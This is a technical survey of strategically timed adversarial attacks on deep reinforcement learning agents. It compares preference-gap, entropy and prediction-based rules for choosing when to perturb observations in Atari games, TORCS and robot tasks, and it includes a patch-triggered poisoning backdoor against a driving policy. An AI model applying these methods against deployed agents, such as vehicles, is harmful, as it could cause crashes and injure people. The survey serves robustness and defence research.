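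An agent that resists attacks can still be unsteady under random noise. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), noise changed one attack-resistant driving agent's actions by at most 0.15, but occasionally changed another's by more than 0.2. According to the paper, deviations of this size are unlikely to have severe consequences, though they could make the ride unpleasant.

### Some mistakes are permanent

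A wrong action does a lot of damage when it leads to a state from which the victim does badly, even if the attacker never interferes again. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. On open ground, many nearby positions lead to similar futures, so an agent can lose almost all its information for a while and still recover. On the bridge, the same loss makes crossing practically impossible, however much the agent trains.

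*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured recovery separately in 82,620 experiments on teams of agents. It defines robustness as the return while a disturbance continues, and resilience as the return when an episode starts in a state produced by a disturbance and then runs without further interference. Some policies had only one of the two. Some performed reliably under continuous disturbance but failed when they started in an unusual state, often because they had rarely met such states in training. Those policies would score well in a test with constant mild noise, even though a single large mistake could ruin the episode.

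Permanent mistakes can happen early in an episode. *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (2019) trained attackers against three victims and found that the attackers perturbed the first steps most often. With an average of seven to nine perturbations per episode, the victims lost an average of 488 to 491 of the 492 points they could lose. The paper presents this as contradicting an assumption it attributes to Lin and colleagues, that attacks work best near the end. But their timing rule depends on the victim's preference between actions and doesn't favour late steps as such. If failure ends the episode, an early failure also forfeits every later reward.

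In many tasks, a single mistake does less damage. When the victim misses a ball in Pong, it loses a point it can't win back, but the next rally starts afresh, and it has to miss 21 balls to lose the game. The attacker therefore needs many successful attacks, and timing helps it avoid wasting perturbations between them. Whether a step is critical can also depend on the victim's route. Schott and colleagues point out that if a slightly longer path avoids the bridge, a robust agent should take it, which removes the attacker's opportunity.

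### Average scores hide the steps that decide an episode

Consider an episode of 100 steps, five of which are decisive. The victim succeeds only if it acts correctly at all five, and mistakes at the other 95 have no effect. If noise reverses each action with a probability of 1%, the victim succeeds with probability

$$0.99^5 \approx 0.95$$

Five certain reversals at randomly chosen steps do more damage. The chance that all five fall on harmless steps is

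$$\frac{95 \times 94 \times 93 \times 92 \times 91}{100 \times 99 \times 98 \times 97 \times 96} \approx 0.77$$

Always reversing the agent's action at one decisive step lowers its success rate to zero. Random noise also causes one wrong action per episode on average, so the two attacks differ only in where the mistakes occur. To lower the success rate to 50%, the noise would have to reverse about 13% of all actions.

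A tester who knows only the average sees an agent that succeeds 95% of the time under noise. But in a test of 20 episodes, the agent has a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of never failing, in which case it appears immune.

Mohan and colleagues' benchmark includes measures that assess bad episodes separately. One is the conditional value at risk, the average return over a chosen share of the worst episodes. In the example, almost all of the worst 5% of episodes are failures, so this measure would reveal the problem if the tester ran enough episodes. It would reveal much less if the noise reversed one action in 10,000, because failures would then occur in only about one episode in 2,000. An attacker who could reach a decisive step would still succeed every time.

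The example favors the attacker by assuming that they know which steps are decisive and always succeed in reversing the action. Suppose instead that each attack works only 20% of the time. Attacking all five decisive steps still cuts the agent's success rate to 33%, while five such attacks at random steps leave it at 95%. Timing can compensate for unreliable perturbations if they have some chance of working at the decisive steps.

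### Direction and timing tested in the same game

The Pong experiments by Kos and Song are useful because they vary the direction and timing of the perturbations separately. Kos and Song trained an A3C agent on 42 × 42 pixel greyscale images until it played optimally for several episodes. Each FGSM perturbation pushed the policy away from its most probable action.

One experiment tested the effect of direction by perturbing every frame with either FGSM or random noise drawn uniformly between 0 and β. The noise had little effect at β = 0.02 or below and severely reduced the score at 0.05 or above. FGSM succeeded at much smaller sizes, including the ε of 0.001 used in the timing experiments. Noise therefore had to be between 20 and 50 times as large as a working FGSM perturbation to do severe damage. For 1,764 inputs, the equal-weight calculation gives a ratio of 73 between an aligned shift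 and the standard deviation of centred noise, which is the same order of magnitude as the experimental result.

The noise in this comparison could only brighten pixels, however, and at β = 0.05 it brightened the image by 0.025 on average, which is 25 times the FGSM bound. Some of the damage at that level may come from this overall brightening and not from randomness, in which case noise centred on zero would need to be even larger to do the same damage.

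Kos and Song tested timing in the comparison from the previous section. Perturbing frames with a high value estimate did much more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, using the same FGSM method and bound. They computed the estimate from the unaltered frame and set the threshold for a high estimate at 1.4. They reasoned that a high value means the agent is close to earning a reward, so this is the time to disrupt it.

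A high value estimate doesn't always mean that the next action matters, because the agent may be in a position where any action works. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) used the opposite rule and attacked when the value estimate was low, for example when a running robot was about to fall. Kos and Song's threshold helps identify when points are decided in Pong, but other tasks may need a different rule.

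The two schedules also differ in how they cluster perturbations. Perturbations at every tenth frame are isolated, whereas a value estimate probably stays above the threshold for several frames in a row. The more effective attack may have caused runs of consecutive mistakes, and in the paddle game an attack can succeed with two consecutive mistakes but fail with two separate ones. A schedule that placed runs of the same length at random times would separate the effect of timing from that of clustering. Without it, the comparison in the previous section shows that the arrangement of about 120 perturbations matters a great deal, but not which feature of the arrangement is responsible.

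The success of reused perturbations, also described there, supports the idea that persistence matters. Reusing each perturbation on the frames in between took the same number of gradient calculations as the ineffective every-tenth-frame attack, so the additional damage came from altering those frames. It also follows that a harmful direction in Pong remains harmful for at least ten frames. Later work is consistent with this. In a comparison reported by Wu and colleagues, constant perturbations reduced performance more than perturbations calculated frame by frame. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) developed perturbations that can be applied in real time because they depend on neither the state nor the observation.

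In their last experiment, Kos and Song retrained the agent with either random noise (β of 0.05 or 0.1) or FGSM perturbations (ε of 0.001 or 0.005) in every frame. They then froze it and tested it against FGSM at ε of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. With enough noise in retraining, the agent became more resistant to FGSM. Agents retrained with FGSM also resisted perturbations larger or smaller than those they had trained on. Retraining with noise can therefore give some protection against a simple attack, but an agent that happens to tolerate noise may still be fragile, as the HalfCheetah results show.

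They called these results preliminary and warned that slower, optimisation-based attacks might still work. They also mapped which action the network chose as they moved away from one frame in the FGSM direction and in a random direction at right angles to it. The map was a patchwork of different actions, and it appeared even more fragmented after retraining, so a smoother boundary between actions around that frame doesn't explain the agent's greater resistance. Li and colleagues later found that, in their teams of agents, robustness to one type of disturbance often failed to carry over to another, which is a further reason for caution.

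These results come from one game and one training algorithm, and Kos and Song presented the scores mainly as plots, so the size of the timing effect is hard to state. Their attack also used far more perturbations than the minimum needed. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises an earlier attack for needing about 120 perturbed states per episode, the same number as Kos and Song's, and attributes this to poor selection of moments. A complete defeat in Pong takes 21 missed balls, so 120 perturbations come to about six per miss.

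### The victim is surest where a mistake costs most

The most serious objection to timed attacks is that critical moments may also be the hardest to exploit. Lin and colleagues reasoned that when a well-trained agent gives every action the same probability, all actions are equally good, and that when it strongly prefers one action, taking that action is critical. But a strong preference is also harder to overturn. For a DQN agent, the gap between two Q-values is both the estimated loss from taking the worse action and the gap a perturbation has to close to make the agent prefer that action.

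Agents that output probabilities can have the same property. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) proves that, under its assumptions, an optimal policy's probabilities are a softmax of its action values. A larger difference in value between two actions then means a larger ratio between their probabilities. The confidence that protects the agent from noise at critical moments should also give it at least some protection from an attacker.

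One reply is that the attacker cares about the chance of success multiplied by the damage. In the background section's Pong example, moving down does 190 times as much damage when the ball arrives as when it is far away, so the attacker should prefer to attack when the ball arrives unless a perturbation is more than 190 times less likely to work then. This reply fails if the perturbation bound makes success impossible, as in the version of the noise calculation where only 1% of the inputs had influence. The best moment may then be slightly earlier, when the victim is less certain but has little time left to correct a mistake.

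Another reply concerns how steeply the network's scores change. Near a given observation, the perturbation needed to reverse an action is roughly

$$\epsilon \approx \frac{\text{gap between the two scores}}{\text{sum of the absolute gradients of that gap}}$$

At critical moments the gap is large, but the gradients may be large too. When the ball is about to arrive, a shift of a few pixels can turn a winning position into a losing one, and a network that distinguishes the two must change its scores quickly between them. If the gradients grow as fast as the gap, the victim's confidence gives it no extra protection. How often this happens has to be measured, and it could differ between networks that play equally well.

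The available evidence is indirect. Lin and colleagues attacked at steps where the preference gap was large, with pixel changes below 0.007, and matched the effect of attacking every step, so strong preferences were not a general barrier in the games they tested. Sun and colleagues also chose steps with widely separated Q-values. Their success in Pong counts against the objection, while the 5% figure in Doom fits it but has other possible explanations. Their redrawn images can also change far more than a small ε would allow, so their results are weak evidence about whether tiny perturbations can overturn a confident choice.

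*Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many attacks target steps where the victim strongly prefers one action, while others target only steps where its Q-values have low variance, to be stealthy. By the reasoning above, the victim's action is easiest to change at these low-variance steps, but changing it there does the least damage.

Episode scores can't show whether the most damaging moments to attack also require larger perturbations, because they combine how often the attack changes the action with how much reward each change loses. A direct test would find the smallest perturbation that changes the victim's action at each step of many episodes, and compare its size with the reward lost by forcing the victim to take the new action. If the required size rose steeply with the lost reward, attackers with a tight perturbation bound would be limited to less damaging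 moments. If it stayed flat, they could use the victim's confidence to choose when to attack.

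## Critical moments read from the agent's own outputs

Under the simplest timing rules, the attacker treats the victim's confidence as a sign that a step matters. At each step, the attacker computes a score from the victim's output and attacks if the score passes a threshold. This requires no simulator, prediction of later states or second agent.

### Two measures of confidence

Lin and colleagues used the action preference gap. For an A3C agent, it is

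$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

For DQN, the attacker uses the gap $c(s) = \max_a p(a) - \min_a p(a)$, where $p(a)$ are the softmax probabilities from the background section. The gap is 0 when all actions are equally probable and close to 1 when the victim is almost certain to take one particular action. The attacker perturbs the observation whenever $c(s) \ge \beta$, so a higher threshold β means fewer attacks. Lin and colleagues set the softmax temperature *T* to 1. Their perturbations aimed at the least preferred action, so the gap is the difference in probability between the action the victim was about to take and the one the attacker wants it to take.

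Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, used the normalised entropy of the action probabilities instead. With *m* available actions,

$$\zeta(s) = -\frac{1}{\ln m}\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

Dividing by ln *m* puts the score between 0 (certain) and 1 (all actions equally probable). Low entropy means high confidence, so this attacker strikes when the score is below the threshold. The table compares the two scores for a victim with four actions.

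| Action probabilities | Preference gap | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

In the second row, the favourite action contributes 0.030 to the entropy sum and the other three contribute 0.046 each. The total is 0.168, and dividing by ln 4 = 1.386 gives 0.12.

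The gap and entropy rules usually agree on when to attack, but they rank the third and last rows differently. The gap rule puts the last row ahead of the third, and the entropy rule puts the third ahead of the last, because entropy depends on all the probabilities and the gap depends only on the highest and lowest.

The third row shows a weakness in both rules. Suppose the first two actions are equally safe and the last two are fatal. The victim has no reason to prefer either safe action, so it splits its probability evenly between them. An attacker who causes a fatal action here does as much damage as in the second row, but both rules rank this step much lower. With β = 0.5, the gap rule would skip it.

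### The first experiments

Lin and colleagues tested the gap rule on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. The attack rate of about 25% mentioned earlier is the lowest rate that matched the every-step attack, averaged over these agents. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in all or nearly all of the games except Pong. Because A3C generally plays Atari games better, Lin and colleagues suggested that stronger agents may also be more robust.

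Qu and colleagues found a counterexample in Space Invaders, where an agent trained with A2C (a close relative of A3C) scored higher than a DQN agent without attacks but deteriorated faster under attack. Their experiments covered six Atari games and four training algorithms: DQN, PPO, A2C and ACKTR, which, like A2C, learns both a policy and a value estimate. The attacker didn't know the network's parameters and could only submit images and read the resulting action probabilities, or the Q-values of a DQN agent after a softmax. Even so, it had more information than someone watching the agent play, who would see only the chosen actions.

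This attacker changed a few pixels by any amount, rather than every pixel slightly. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the best candidates, searched for pixel positions and brightness values that would make another action more probable than the victim's original choice. It kept ten candidates at a time, stopped as soon as one succeeded, and gave up after 400 evaluations. The search was much faster when it started from the perturbation that had worked on the previously attacked frame, and sometimes that perturbation worked again unchanged.

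The most striking result came from Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball to break bricks. Changing a single pixel in an average of six frames, about 1% of the 535 in an average game, cut the DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7. Breakout suits such an attack because each missed ball costs one of five lives, so six attacks are just over one per life.

At the same threshold, the attacker perturbed 27 frames against the PPO agent. Qu and colleagues attribute the low number of attacks on DQN agents to the softmax, which turns Q-values into probabilities that behave differently from those a network learns directly. Attack rates at a shared threshold therefore can't show which algorithm is easier to defeat.

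### Reruns and comparisons with random timing

These experiments are from 2017 and 2019, but a 2026 comparison of attacks by He and colleagues includes Lin and colleagues' rule. The table shows average returns over ten runs when the attacker knew the victim's network. The every-step attack used FGSM. The last column, calculated from the returns, gives the timed attack's damage as a share of the every-step attack's.

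| Game | Algorithm | No attack | Every step | Timed by gap | Share of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | DQN | 355.8 | 34.3 | 57.7 | 93% |
| Breakout | A3C | 384.5 | 35.5 | 55.4 | 94% |
| Breakout | TRPO | 415.6 | 34.6 | 58.5 | 94% |
| Breakout | PPO | 426.6 | 40.6 | 44.4 | 99% |
| Pong | DQN | 19.8 | −20.3 | −17.9 | 94% |
| Pong | A3C | 21.0 | −20.4 | −10.8 | 77% |
| Pong | TRPO | 20.6 | −20.5 | −12.8 | 81% |
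| Pong | PPO | 21.0 | −19.6 | −14.7 | 88% |

The timed attack came close to the every-step attack in Breakout but fell clearly short against three of the four Pong agents. He et al. attribute this to the difficulty of finding critical states. The returns confirm that the rule does a lot of damage, but they can't confirm that it needs only a quarter of the steps, because they don't show how many steps the timed attack used.

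The attacks ranked differently when the attacker had to craft perturbations on a substitute network. In Breakout, victims then scored 68 to 70 points under the timed attack and 118 to 130 under the every-step attack, so attacking at every step was again far from the best possible attack. In Pong, neither attack did much harm.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. He and colleagues measured an average of 13.4 milliseconds per perturbation for the timed attack in Pong, compared with 5.3 for FGSM. Both are shorter than the 50 to 67 milliseconds between an Atari agent's decisions at normal playing speed.

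These results don't show that the rule chooses good steps, because neither Lin and colleagues nor Qu and colleagues compared their chosen steps with an equal number of random ones. If attacking any quarter of the steps were enough to ruin a game, a random schedule would do just as well.

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2020) included random timing in their study of disrupted sensors, *Enhanced Adversarial Strategically-Timed Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They focused on jamming, in which an attacker floods a vehicle's sensors with pulses, and cited work suggesting that such attacks are feasible on a Tesla Model S. They attacked three simulated machines: a robot arm that follows a target, a vehicle that collects yellow bananas and avoids blue ones, and a small self-driving car.

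The experiments used three kinds of disturbance. The first replaced the whole observation with zeros, a large change that a strong jamming pulse might cause. The second passed the combined sensor data through a Gaussian filter. The third, an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.3, was the only one computed to mislead the victim.

Yang and colleagues also modified the preference gap. They gave each action a weight, initially 1, and multiplied it after every step by $e^{-\eta Q(s,a)}$, where η controls how fast the weights change. The softmax uses these weights, so the score depends on earlier steps as well as the current one. Yang and colleagues proved a bound on how far the weighted score can fall behind that of the best single action over an episode, but the result doesn't bound the damage to the victim's return.

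The table gives average returns over ten runs for each kind of disturbance. Both threshold rules used the victim agent's outputs, and the threshold for the ordinary gap was 0.3.

| Task | Algorithm | No attack | Random steps | Ordinary gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | DQN | 30.2 | 22.8 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Robot arm | A3C | 30.1 | 23.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Banana collector | DQN | 12.1 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
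| Banana collector | A3C | 12.1 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Self-driving car | DQN | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Self-driving car | A3C | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Both rules did much more damage than random timing, and the weighted gap did the most in every row. An attacker trained by evolutionary search, without access to the victim's parameters, did about as well as the ordinary gap.

However, the random attacker could interfere at most 40 times per episode, and Yang and colleagues don't report how often the threshold rules triggered attacks. If those rules triggered more, part of their advantage comes from the number of attacks. Averaging over the three disturbances also hides whether timing helped with the crude ones or only with FGSM.

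In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) gave both attackers the same budget. Their victim learned to drive in a racing game by imitating recordings of a PPO agent, rather than by reinforcement learning. The attacker had added a small patch to the corner of 5% of the recorded images in which the PPO agent accelerated. The victim learned to associate the patch with accelerating, so showing it the patch later usually made it accelerate.

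The attacker could show the patch at 100 steps per episode. One version chose the steps at random, and the other used steps where the entropy of the victim's action probabilities was below 0.005 and the victim was not already going to accelerate. The table gives average returns over 100 episodes.

| Patch | No attack | 100 random steps | 100 low-entropy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 832.7 | 795.0 | −4,731.7 |
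| Random pattern | 858.4 | 842.0 | 577.4 |

With the patterned patch, low-entropy timing did about 17 times as much damage as random timing. The red patch caused a collapse, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the standard error was 1,179 points. A few disastrous episodes may account for much of the average.

This is good evidence that choosing steps by entropy can beat choosing them at random, but two other differences contributed. The altered images were 5% of those labelled "accelerate" and 2.31% of all images, so the PPO agent accelerated about 46% of the time. If the victim drove similarly, nearly half the random attacks triggered an action it would have taken anyway, though these wasted attacks alone can't explain a seventeenfold difference. The entropy attacker also used its budget on the first steps that qualified, which could put many attacks close together. As with the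 Pong experiments by Kos and Song, a random schedule with the same clustering would make the comparison cleaner.

### Confidence is not consequence

An attacker needs to know how much return a wrong action would lose, but confidence measures how strongly the victim prefers one action over the others. In the example with two safe and two fatal actions, the victim divided its preference between the safe ones, so its confidence was low even though a wrong action would have been fatal. Confidence can also be high when the choice doesn't matter. If all actions lead to the same return, training neither rewards nor punishes a strong preference for one of them, so the victim may keep that preference.

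As mentioned in the previous section, a value threshold, such as the one Kos and Song used in Pong, can trigger an attack when the victim's choice of action doesn't matter. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, for example, the victim's state value is high but no action can change the outcome. A preference gap computed from accurate Q-values would be zero here, so the attacker would rightly wait.

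Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well an agent's confidence predicts how much return it loses by acting randomly. They wanted to tell human supervisors when an agent needs watching. They paused a game, replaced the agent's next *n* actions with random ones, returned control to the agent and recorded how much discounted return it lost. They repeated this until the average loss was stable, for 1,000 moments per agent and for *n* from 1 to 32.

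They then compared the losses with two variants of the preference gap. For A3C agents, they used the difference between the logarithms of the highest and lowest probabilities. For agents trained with APE-X, a method based on DQN, they used the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values. The agents played Pong and Beamrider, a shooting game.

Grushin and colleagues describe the relationship as noisy and weak. In Beamrider, taking up to four random actions caused almost no measured loss at many of the moments with the highest A3C scores. In Pong, middling A3C scores seemed to understate the importance of those moments.

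The scores were still informative. In Beamrider, the A3C agent's score just before it lost was among the top 5% of all its scores in 47% of cases. For the APE-X agent, this was 22%. If the scores were unrelated to losing, the figure would be about 5%.

A noisy score can be good enough for an attacker who can perturb many steps. If it marks a harmless step as critical, the attacker wastes one perturbation, and if it misses a critical step, the attacker may find another later. A missed step is more serious for someone testing an agent's safety, because the agent could survive every attack timed by the score and still have a fatal weakness at a step the score missed.

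These measurements don't show how well the rules would work in an attack, because random actions do less harm than actions an attacker chooses. If one action in ten is fatal and the rest are harmless, a single random action causes a failure only 10% of the time, but an attacker who can cause the fatal action succeeds every time. Such a moment would look much less critical in Grushin and colleagues' test than it is.

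### How the temperature changes the choice

With two actions, the softmax version of the preference gap simplifies to

$$c = \tanh\left(\frac{Q_1 - Q_2}{2T}\right)$$

where $Q_1$ is the larger Q-value. In the invented Pong example from the background section, the Q-values differ by 0.02 when the ball is far away and by 2 when it arrives. At *T* = 1, the gaps are 0.01 and 0.76, so a threshold of 0.5 selects only the arrival. At *T* = 0.01, they are 0.76 and almost exactly 1, and the same threshold selects both moments. At *T* = 10, it selects neither.

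Dividing all rewards by ten has the same effect on the gap as multiplying *T* by ten. A threshold that works in one game may therefore trigger attacks constantly or never in another, even at the same temperature. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* criticises threshold rules partly because the attacker must set the threshold by hand.

With only two actions, adjusting the threshold can make up for a badly chosen temperature, because the larger difference in Q-values always gives the larger gap. With more actions, the temperature can change which step ranks higher:

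| Q-values | Loss from worst action | Gap at *T* = 1 | Gap at *T* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, −1 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.97 |

The worst action does four times as much damage in the top row as in the other step. The rule correctly ranks the top row higher at *T* = 1, but ranks it lower at *T* = 0.1. The three good actions share the probability, so none gets more than about a third, however certain the victim is to avoid the bad one.

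An attacker can avoid this problem by using the raw difference between Q-values, as Grushin and colleagues did for APE-X. Their logarithmic score for A3C also handles divided preferences better. A step with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 scores ln 97 ≈ 4.6, and one with 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01 scores ln 49 ≈ 3.9. These scores are close, whereas the ordinary gap is twice as large for the first step as for the second.

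Yang and colleagues' score for DQN also differs in using $e^{-Q}$ where the usual softmax uses $e^{Q}$, so it responds to an action that stands out as bad rather than good. With equal weights and *T* = 1, it gives 0.61 for the top row of the table and 0.11 for the bottom row, a much clearer separation than 0.28 and 0.14. This might partly explain why their rule beat the ordinary gap against DQN, but it can't explain the results for A3C, where they applied the weights to ordinary action probabilities.

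### Continuous actions and damage that takes two attacks

The preference gap can be computed only for a finite list of actions, which a DDPG agent doesn't have. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this as a limitation of Lin and colleagues' rule. The paper also reports that the rule needed five or six steps in Atari games but about 80 in the driving simulator TORCS, where an attack that predicted ahead needed one step.

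Kalra and colleagues point out that an attacker could also calculate entropy for some continuous agents, namely those whose policy draws actions from a bell curve, as PPO does on simulated robots. The entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width. If the network changes the centre of the curve from step to step but keeps the width fixed, every step has the same entropy, and the attacker can't use it to choose when to attack.

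Even a perfect one-step score would fail to detect damage that takes several attacks to cause. In the paddle game from the section on the timing problem, the agent misses the ball only if it is attacked at both of the last two steps. A gap computed from exact Q-values would therefore be zero until the first attack, so an attacker that waits for the gap to exceed a positive threshold would never attack.

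Using the victim's action probabilities would cause the opposite problem. The victim always chooses the correct action, so its preference gap is 1 at every step. The attacker would use both attacks at steps 1 and 2, and the paddle would be back in position by step 4.

Grushin and colleagues' measurements show a similar effect in a real game. In Beamrider, a single random action did little harm to the A3C agent unless the score at that moment was above 5, meaning that the agent's most probable action was at least 148 times as probable as its least probable one. With 16 random actions in a row, losses were noticeably larger even at moments with scores as low as 1. To recognise such moments, an attacker has to estimate what a run of wrong actions would do, which the victim's output at a single step doesn't show.

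## Critical moments found by predicting ahead

Some attackers use a model of the environment to predict where the victim will end up if left alone and where it will end up after a few forced mistakes. They attack only if the difference is large enough. The comparison can reveal damage that takes several attacks to cause.

### The critical point attack, step by step

Jianwen Sun, Tianwei Zhang and colleagues introduced the critical point attack in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained a network, the prediction model, to take a state and an action and output the next state. To look further ahead, the attacker feeds each predicted state back into the model. At every step *t*, the attacker then does the following:

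1. Predict the unattacked path. The victim's policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next state, and this repeats until the attacker has a predicted state *M* steps ahead, $s_{t+M}$.
2. List the possible sequences of *N* forced actions, where *N* is no larger than *M*.
3. For each sequence, predict the path again, with the forced actions in the first *N* steps and the victim's own choices in the rest. This gives a second end state, $s'_{t+M}$.
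4. Compare the two end states with a danger function *T* (not the softmax temperature), which a person writes for the task and which is high when the victim is in trouble.
5. If the difference exceeds a threshold Δ, perturb the next *N* observations to cause the forced actions. Otherwise, wait and start again at the next step.

The condition for attacking is

$$|T(s'_{t+M}) - T(s_{t+M})| > \Delta$$

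The paper describes the attacker as picking the most harmful sequence, but the published algorithm accepts the first one that passes the threshold. The absolute value can also cause mistakes, because if *T* measures distance from safety, a forced action that made the victim much safer would pass the threshold.

The paddle game from the section on the timing problem shows what this method adds. Suppose *N* and *M* are both 2 and *T* is the paddle's distance from the landing point. At step 1, two forced mistakes would raise *T* from 0 to 2, so an attacker with a threshold of 1.5 would attack immediately and the paddle would recover. If *T* instead measures the distance only once the ball has arrived, it is zero on every predicted path until step 19, when two forced mistakes lead to a distance of 2, so the attacker correctly strikes at steps 19 and 20.

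A larger *M* lets the attacker see whether the victim would recover. With *N* = 2 and *M* = 3, an attacker at step 18 predicts two mistakes followed by a correction, which leaves the paddle one unit away when the ball arrives. This distance is below the threshold, so the attacker waits.

But the attacker succeeded in this example because someone wrote a danger function that ignores distance until the ball arrives. The functions for Pong and Breakout contain similar knowledge:

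$$T(s) = p(s)\,\delta(s)$$

Here δ is the distance between the paddle and the ball, and *p* is the probability that the ball is heading for the side where the victim can lose it. Part of the attack's success therefore comes from its designers' knowledge of the game.

### Results in two games and a driving simulator

Jianwen Sun and colleagues attacked A3C agents in Pong and Breakout and a DDPG agent in TORCS, a racing simulator. In Pong and Breakout, they needed at least two forced actions to make the paddle miss the ball, so they set *N* and *M* to 2. In TORCS, a single wrong steering angle was enough, but its effect took a few steps to appear, so they used *N* = 1 and *M* = 3. Their danger function for TORCS was the car's distance from the centre of the road. At each step, the attacker tried 200 steering angles.

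The table compares the number of attacked steps with the number the preference-gap rule needed for a similar effect. Percentages are attack rates.

| Task | Critical point attack | Preference-gap rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 6 (9.0%) |
| Breakout | 2 | 5 (4.5%) |
| TORCS | 1 | about 80 of 400 (20%) |

Because the gap rule can't be used on a DDPG agent, the researchers trained another victim with A3C for the TORCS comparison and gave it seven steering positions to choose from.

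The critical point attacker had much more information than the gap rule uses. Its prediction model learned from about 20 million frames, sampled while the victim was training. Few attackers of a deployed agent would have such data. In the Atari games, the model predicted the console's memory instead of the screen, because an image doesn't directly give quantities such as the ball's position. The victim can't take predicted memory as input, so an attacker who wants to know its next action has to reconstruct the image or estimate the action some other way.

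The researchers tested the predictions in TORCS on one drive by the DDPG agent. They predicted how dangerous each possible steering angle would be at each step, then tried the attacks in the simulator. The predictions identified critical moments with 81.5% accuracy. This is encouraging for a model looking three steps ahead, but it comes from one drive, and accuracy can be misleading when most attacks are harmless. If 80% were harmless, a model that always predicted safety would be 80% accurate without identifying any critical moments.

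The attacker also has to choose the threshold Δ for each task. Values between 9 and 56 worked in Pong, and between 23 and 43 in Breakout. In TORCS, where the scale is different, the attack did the most damage at about 0.82. A lower threshold triggers attacks that do little harm, while a higher one may never trigger an attack.

### Straight roads and corners

In Pong and Breakout, the gap rule and the critical point attack rated similar moments as important. In TORCS, their ratings differed. On one drive, the gap rule gave higher ratings to steps 65 to 95, when the car was going straight, while the critical point attack gave higher ratings to steps 105 to 135, when the car was near a corner.

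Jianwen Sun and colleagues explain that the victim earns more reward on a straight road and therefore strongly prefers its chosen action, even though a mistake there isn't critical. The reward in TORCS rises with speed along the road and falls with distance from the centre. After a wrong turn on a straight road, the car immediately loses some reward but has room to recover. Near a corner, the car is less stable and the same mistake can cause a crash.

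The seven steering positions may also have contributed. If they are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, one of them is straight ahead, so a straight road has one clearly best action. But a corner might call for an angle of 0.5, which lies between the positions at 0.33 and 0.67. If both are acceptable, the victim may split its probability between them, as in the previous section's example with two safe actions. Its preference gap would then be small at the corner, where a wrong turn is most dangerous.

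This disagreement is the best evidence that looking ahead can improve timing. In Pong, the victim's preference is strongest roughly when a point is at stake, so a one-step score works fairly well. In driving, the steps with the strongest preference can differ from those where a mistake is hard to undo.

### Why the gap rule needed so few steps in the reruns

The gap rule's attack rates of 9.0% and 4.5% are far below the 25% that Lin and colleagues reported, but the attack counts may not cover whole games. Six steps at a rate of 9.0% imply a period of about 67 steps, and five at 4.5% imply about 111. Kos and Song's Pong episodes lasted about 1,250 frames, so 67 steps is more likely to be one rally than a whole game. The paper also compares these counts with results for "one life cycle". If each count covers one lost point, losing a full game of Pong by 21 points would take about 126 attacks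 under the gap rule and 42 under the critical point attack.

This explains the small counts but not the low rates, since attacking 9% of each rally also means attacking about 9% of the game. Several other differences could explain the rates:

- The 25% was an average over five games and two training algorithms. Pong was among the games, but Breakout and TORCS were not.
- Lin and colleagues looked for the lowest rate that matched an every-step attack. The reruns looked for the rate that matched the critical point attack, which may be an easier target.
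- The victims were different networks, and the perturbations may have succeeded at different rates. Both groups used the Carlini-Wagner method, but Lin and colleagues stopped each search once the largest pixel change fell below 0.007. The 2020 paper says the method can mislead a network on every input. An attacker whose perturbations always work needs fewer of them.

No experiment distinguishes between these explanations. In TORCS, the rule's 20% was close to the original figure, so the large reduction applies only to the two paddle games. The critical point attack has had less testing than the gap rule. He and colleagues describe it in their 2026 paper, but of the two, they included only the gap rule in their comparison of attacks.

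### Steering the victim to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues had already used prediction in 2017 for their "enchanting attack", which tries to bring the victim to a particular state after *H* steps. An attacker might use it to steer a car towards an obstacle, creating a critical moment instead of waiting for one.

Lin and colleagues trained a network, without any information from the victim, to predict future video frames from the current image and a sequence of actions. They planned attacks with the cross-entropy method, which drew 2,000 action sequences, kept the 400 whose predicted final images were closest to the target, and adjusted the probability of each action to match those 400 before sampling again. After five rounds, the attacker chose the best sequence and perturbed the observation to make the victim take the first action in that sequence. The attacker then observed the real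 next state and planned again, so a failed perturbation or a wrong prediction didn't ruin the rest of the attack.

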